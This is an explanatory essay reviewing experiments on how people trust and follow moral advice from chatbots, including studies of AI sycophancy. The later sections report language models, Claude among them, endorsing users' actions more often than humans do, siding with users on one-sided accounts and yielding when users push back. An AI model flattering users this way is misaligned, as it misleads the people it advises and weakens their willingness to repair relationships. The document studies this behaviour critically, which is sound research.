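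## Experiments on people who receive moral advice from machines

People already ask chatbots for moral advice. Psychologists have begun to measure how much people trust this advice and whether it changes their minds.

### How often people ask

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations with its chatbot from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do, for example in questions beginning "Should I". Health and wellness made up 27% of this group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

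Questions about relationships were therefore about 0.7% of all the conversations. That figure leaves out many questions about what one person owes another, because Anthropic put each conversation in a single category, and parenting, ethics and spirituality had their own categories. The question from the woman whose mother has dementia might have been counted under health or money. The figures also cover only Claude's users, and a Claude model sorted the conversations.

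Surveys suggest that a large share of young people have turned to AI for personal advice or support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite one in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to AI instead of real people for "serious conversations", and another in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites a lower Pew Research Center figure of 12% for American teenagers who turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance. These numbers are compatible with Anthropic's, which come from a sample of conversations, because someone who asks about her boyfriend once and her homework two hundred times counts fully in a survey but hardly at all in such a sample.

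### Distrust in principle, influence in practice

Psychologists have known for decades that people often prefer a human expert to a statistical model that does just as well. People also lose confidence in the model faster than in the expert after seeing both make the same mistake. In 2018 Bigman and Gray found a similar aversion to machines that make moral decisions in areas such as transport, parole and health care. This aversion seemed to come from a belief that machines have no inner experience.

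In a 2023 experiment, by contrast, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice favoured it, and it made no difference whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or a human adviser. However, few people have to make such a choice, and the participants only read a fixed text.

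### Janet's week

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four studies with 2,604 participants, all UK residents. They preregistered each study, recording their plan before collecting the data so that they could not later choose an analysis to suit the result. The second study, with 1,030 people, comes closest to the daughter's problem.

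In one case, an engineer called Janet has planned to spend a week volunteering for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. Her mother is stuck at home after an operation and feels lonely. Janet can volunteer as planned or spend the week with her mother. In a similar case, Simon has saved some money to give away. He can donate it to a malaria charity that would save many children abroad, or help to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

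Both cases test impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally. Each participant read one of them and a case about killing one person to save others, such as smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding the people hiding with it.

Participants first gave their own opinion and then read a recommendation. Half had only human advisers and half had only AI advisers. A utilitarian adviser told Janet to think of the greater good and rebuild houses, which would make more people happy. A non-utilitarian adviser said that people have special duties to those close to them, and that her mother needed support. Each participant saw a utilitarian adviser in one case and a non-utilitarian adviser in the other.

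Most participants sided with Janet's mother. Across the two cases about helping, 66.9% took the non-utilitarian side, 21.9% the utilitarian side, and the rest were unsure. People were almost evenly divided on the cases about killing, with 47% against and 45% in favour. About twice as many people endorsed killing someone for the greater good as endorsed putting distant strangers ahead of somebody close.

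Participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human who gave the same advice. They were less willing to rely on the AI for other problems, and they said they would blame someone more for following its advice. If a daughter takes a chatbot's advice about moving a parent into a nursing home, her brothers may blame her for it even if they would have accepted the same advice from a priest.

Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less, but most participants disagreed with those advisers. Myers and Everett therefore compared people who agreed equally with the advice. In the cases about helping, the type of advice then made no significant difference to trust, although participants still trusted AI less. In the cases about killing, participants still trusted the utilitarian adviser less. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a short summary on the project's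 website, mentions the lower trust in advisers who put strangers first but not the effect of agreement.

The result for Janet and Simon needs checking against the data. The published table gives a p-value of 0.861 for the type of advice, so chance could easily explain the difference. But the F statistic beside it is 74.49, which would normally all but rule out chance, so the two numbers can't describe the same test. If the p-value is right, a high trust rating in these cases mostly reflects the adviser's agreement with what people already believed.

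Participants were more surprised when an AI took the non-utilitarian side. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who agreed with a human's, as if they thought the AI had been right by luck. In a later study with 377 people, Myers and Everett described four unlabelled advisers and asked which was most likely to be an AI. Almost half (48.5%) picked the one who always recommended killing one person to save more. Users may therefore half expect utilitarian advice from a chatbot and be pleasantly surprised when it doesn't give it.

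In the same study, one adviser refused to sacrifice a colleague to save five people but agreed to do so to save about a thousand. Participants trusted this adviser less than one who refused every time. On Dancy's view, a good judge responds to relevant changes in a case, so an AI that did this might lose users' trust.

Nobody in these studies talked to an adviser or had to live with the outcome. Janet's choice is also simpler than the daughter's, because it lasts a week and she is weighing her mother's needs against those of strangers, not against her own children and job.

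### The uncle and the laptop

Landes and colleagues measured both how much people trust advice and whether it changes their answers. They used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and consideration for someone else. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers he could get $300 online.

Their first study had 189 participants and, unlike the other two, was not preregistered. Each participant read six dilemmas with four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy. The advice was either always selfish or always altruistic.

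Participants then marked their own view on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, and labelling the advice as a philosopher's or an AI's made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

In the second study, 490 people first answered one of two dilemmas, the laptop or a used car. They then chatted with a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave half of them sensible advice and the other half nonsense, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. Finally, everyone saw AdviceAI's advice on their original dilemma, with the text taken from the first study, and answered the dilemma again.

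People who had seen AdviceAI give nonsensical advice rated the quality of its advice at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38.0 in the other group. But Landes and colleagues' estimates imply that the selfish advice that followed moved answers by about 18 points in both groups. The altruistic advice had a smaller effect, perhaps because many participants already thought that the man should keep his word.

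These figures probably overstate how persuasive AI advice is in general. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and car dilemmas because AI advice had worked on them in the first study. They had found no significant effect in three of that study's six dilemmas.

The third study tested whether the reasons given for advice matter. Each of its 663 participants received one of three versions of selfish advice from a competent AdviceAI. The first version gave the original reasons, such as what the man could do with another $100. The second recommended the higher price and then only restated the situation. The third gave the absurd reasons that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the sale.

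| Reasons given | Average change in participants' answers (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | roughly 10 points more selfish |
| No added reasons | 6.9 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | 6.9 points less selfish |

The figure for good reasons is calculated from the top two groups' combined average of 8.4 points. The difference between those groups could have been chance, so Landes and colleagues found no evidence that good reasons persuaded people more than a bare recommendation. Absurd reasons clearly made the advice less effective. They may even have pushed people the other way, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution. In a separate experiment published in 2026, Krügel and colleagues also found that adding a justification did not change how persuasive ChatGPT's advice was.

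Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough unless something in it looks obviously wrong. This is probably right for many users, but the third study is weaker evidence than it appears. The version without reasons still mentioned the higher price, and it's obvious why a person might want $300 instead of $200, so participants could have supplied the reason themselves. A better test would use advice whose reasons are harder to guess, such as a recommendation to turn down a free place at a day centre because new surroundings frighten the mother.

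The original selfish advice also assured participants that the uncle would probably understand, but none of the versions suggested ringing him to ask.

### Why distrust does not prevent deference

When Myers and Everett asked people how trustworthy an adviser was, people gave the machine lower ratings. This is compatible with the result from Landes and colleagues, who also asked what the man should do about the laptop and found that people followed the machine's advice as readily as the philosopher's.

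Someone may think chatbots are unreliable in general and still find nothing wrong with a particular four-sentence reply, so a low trust rating doesn't rule out a change of mind. The distrust was also mild. Most of Myers and Everett's participants rated AI above the middle of the scale, and people can shift an answer by 7 or 18 points out of 100 without trusting the adviser completely.

People may not notice that AI advice has changed their answers. In the third study, participants largely said that AdviceAI had not affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was itself a reason to change them. Those who had read good reasons reported rethinking more than those who had read none, though the two groups' answers changed by similar amounts. Low trust in AI advice, as measured by a survey, does not mean that the advice has little influence.

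The distrust might also fade for a poor reason, which is that people may assume a more intelligent machine is a more moral one. A model can get much better at mathematics without learning anything about what people owe to others. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, describes nine preregistered studies of this assumption, with 3,895 participants. In two of them, participants rated an AI, read that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent, and then rated it as more moral than before. They also thought it was more dangerous, so their opinion of it didn't improve in every way.

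### Chatbots that take the user's side

Advice can also go wrong because the adviser wants to please or its training has led it to. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues measured it in 11 language models by checking how often the models approved of what a user had done.

They collected 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, on Reddit or in advice columns. GPT-4o then sorted the replies into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, those that explicitly didn't, and those that did neither. The endorsement rate is

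endorsements ÷ (endorsements + refusals to endorse).

People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 47% more. Cheng and colleagues don't make it entirely clear whether the models' rate was about 57% or about 86%, though their chart suggests the higher figure. The calculation leaves out every reply that took no explicit side, so for a typical model only about 885 of the 3,027 replies remained. When they counted the excluded replies differently, the models still endorsed users more than people did.

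A harder test used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels that also supplied situations for Delphi. The top-voted comment on every post said that the writer was in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models' answer was that the writer was not at fault. A Reddit crowd can be mistaken, and Cheng and colleagues say that the human answers probably reflect American norms. Because the test included only posts in which the crowd had blamed the writer, the models could disagree with the crowd only in the writer's favour. The test therefore can't show whether their answers were also too harsh on some people.

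Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments on how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute with relatives, housemates or others, and read an AI reply saying they were in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants described a real conflict from their past, such as having excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour either as justified or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

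Afterwards, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how right they had been. They also rated three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Cheng and colleagues averaged these three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

| Difference between the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbot | Imagined dispute | Own past conflict |
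|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effect on people's own conflicts was smaller, as one would expect, since they had lived through the events and had their own opinions about them. Willingness fell by half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 10%. Participants also rated the agreeing chatbot's replies higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They called both chatbots objective and fair about equally often. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally make them more sycophantic.

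The comparison makes the harm hard to judge. One chatbot defended the user and the other condemned them, so the 0.49 effect could come from the first discouraging apologies, the second pressing for them, or both. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have owed no apology, and for them the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. A third group that talked to a chatbot with no instructions to take sides would have helped separate these effects.

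Cheng, Lee and colleagues published a later version of this work, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. It reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. According to the abstract, a single interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

### Hearing only one side

Suppose the daughter asks a chatbot whether she owes her elder brother an apology. She says he has done nothing for their mother for months, and that last night she finally shouted at him on the phone. She doesn't know that he has been paying for the morning carer, and that their mother asked him to keep it quiet. Any reply based on her account will probably be wrong, even though she is being honest, because the account leaves this out.

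A chatbot with no tendency to flatter would have the same problem, as it would with the husband in Ayyad's example. If the brother described the quarrel to the same chatbot, he might well be told that his sister owed him an apology, and both siblings could end up more certain than before.

This matters more for duties to a particular person than for most moral questions. Someone can decide whether shoplifting is wrong without asking the shopkeeper. But what the daughter owes her brother depends partly on things only he can tell her, such as whether he took her remark at Easter as a promise, how much the shouting hurt, and whether he has already forgiven it.

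A chatbot that advises a woman about a conflict with her brother hears only her side. It can reduce this problem by asking what he would say, or by making its answer conditional on facts she could check with him. Cheng and colleagues found that their agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person and that person's point of view significantly less often than the disagreeing one did. They suggest that this may be how flattery makes people less willing to make amends. Their study wasn't designed to test this explanation, but it would explain why people felt so sure of themselves after discussing an absent person with the chatbot.

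Anthropic found the same pattern in ordinary use. Its classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude commonly agreed that the other person was in the wrong when it had only the user's account.

Users often bring about sycophancy themselves by arguing with the chatbot. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of all guidance conversations in which users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% of those in which they did not. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere, sometimes by adding a lot of one-sided detail. A person who argues until the chatbot gives in is mistaken to treat its answer as an outside opinion, because it only repeats her own view.

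Anthropic used invented conversations of this kind to train later models. To test those models, it had them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things changed between the models. It also used its own models to grade the results, and people checked only a small subset.

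### What people do afterwards

None of these experiments recorded whether anyone apologised, kept a promise or visited a parent. Minutes after the chat, participants in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment reported what they intended to do about conflicts that some of them may have settled long before. The researchers limited them to four types of fairly minor dispute to avoid causing distress. A daughter deciding where her mother will live has much more at stake, which could make her more careful or more eager to be told the answer.

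It is also unclear how long the effects last. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Those conversations lasted several turns and concerned facts. Landes and colleagues think the effects they found may be much shorter-lived, since people seemed to respond to the recommendation and not to the reasons for it.

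All three research teams recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Landes and colleagues, like Myers and Everett, recruited only people in the United Kingdom. In North Macedonia, where neglecting one's parents brings public shame, Janet's choice might look even easier, and advice to abandon her mother might persuade almost nobody.

Transcripts of real conversations record genuine problems, but they stop when the user closes the window. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to other support, such as family, friends or professionals. It could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked, and it proposes interviewing users later. For questions about what one person owes another, researchers would need to interview the other person too, because a user may remember apologising to her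 brother when he remembers no apology.
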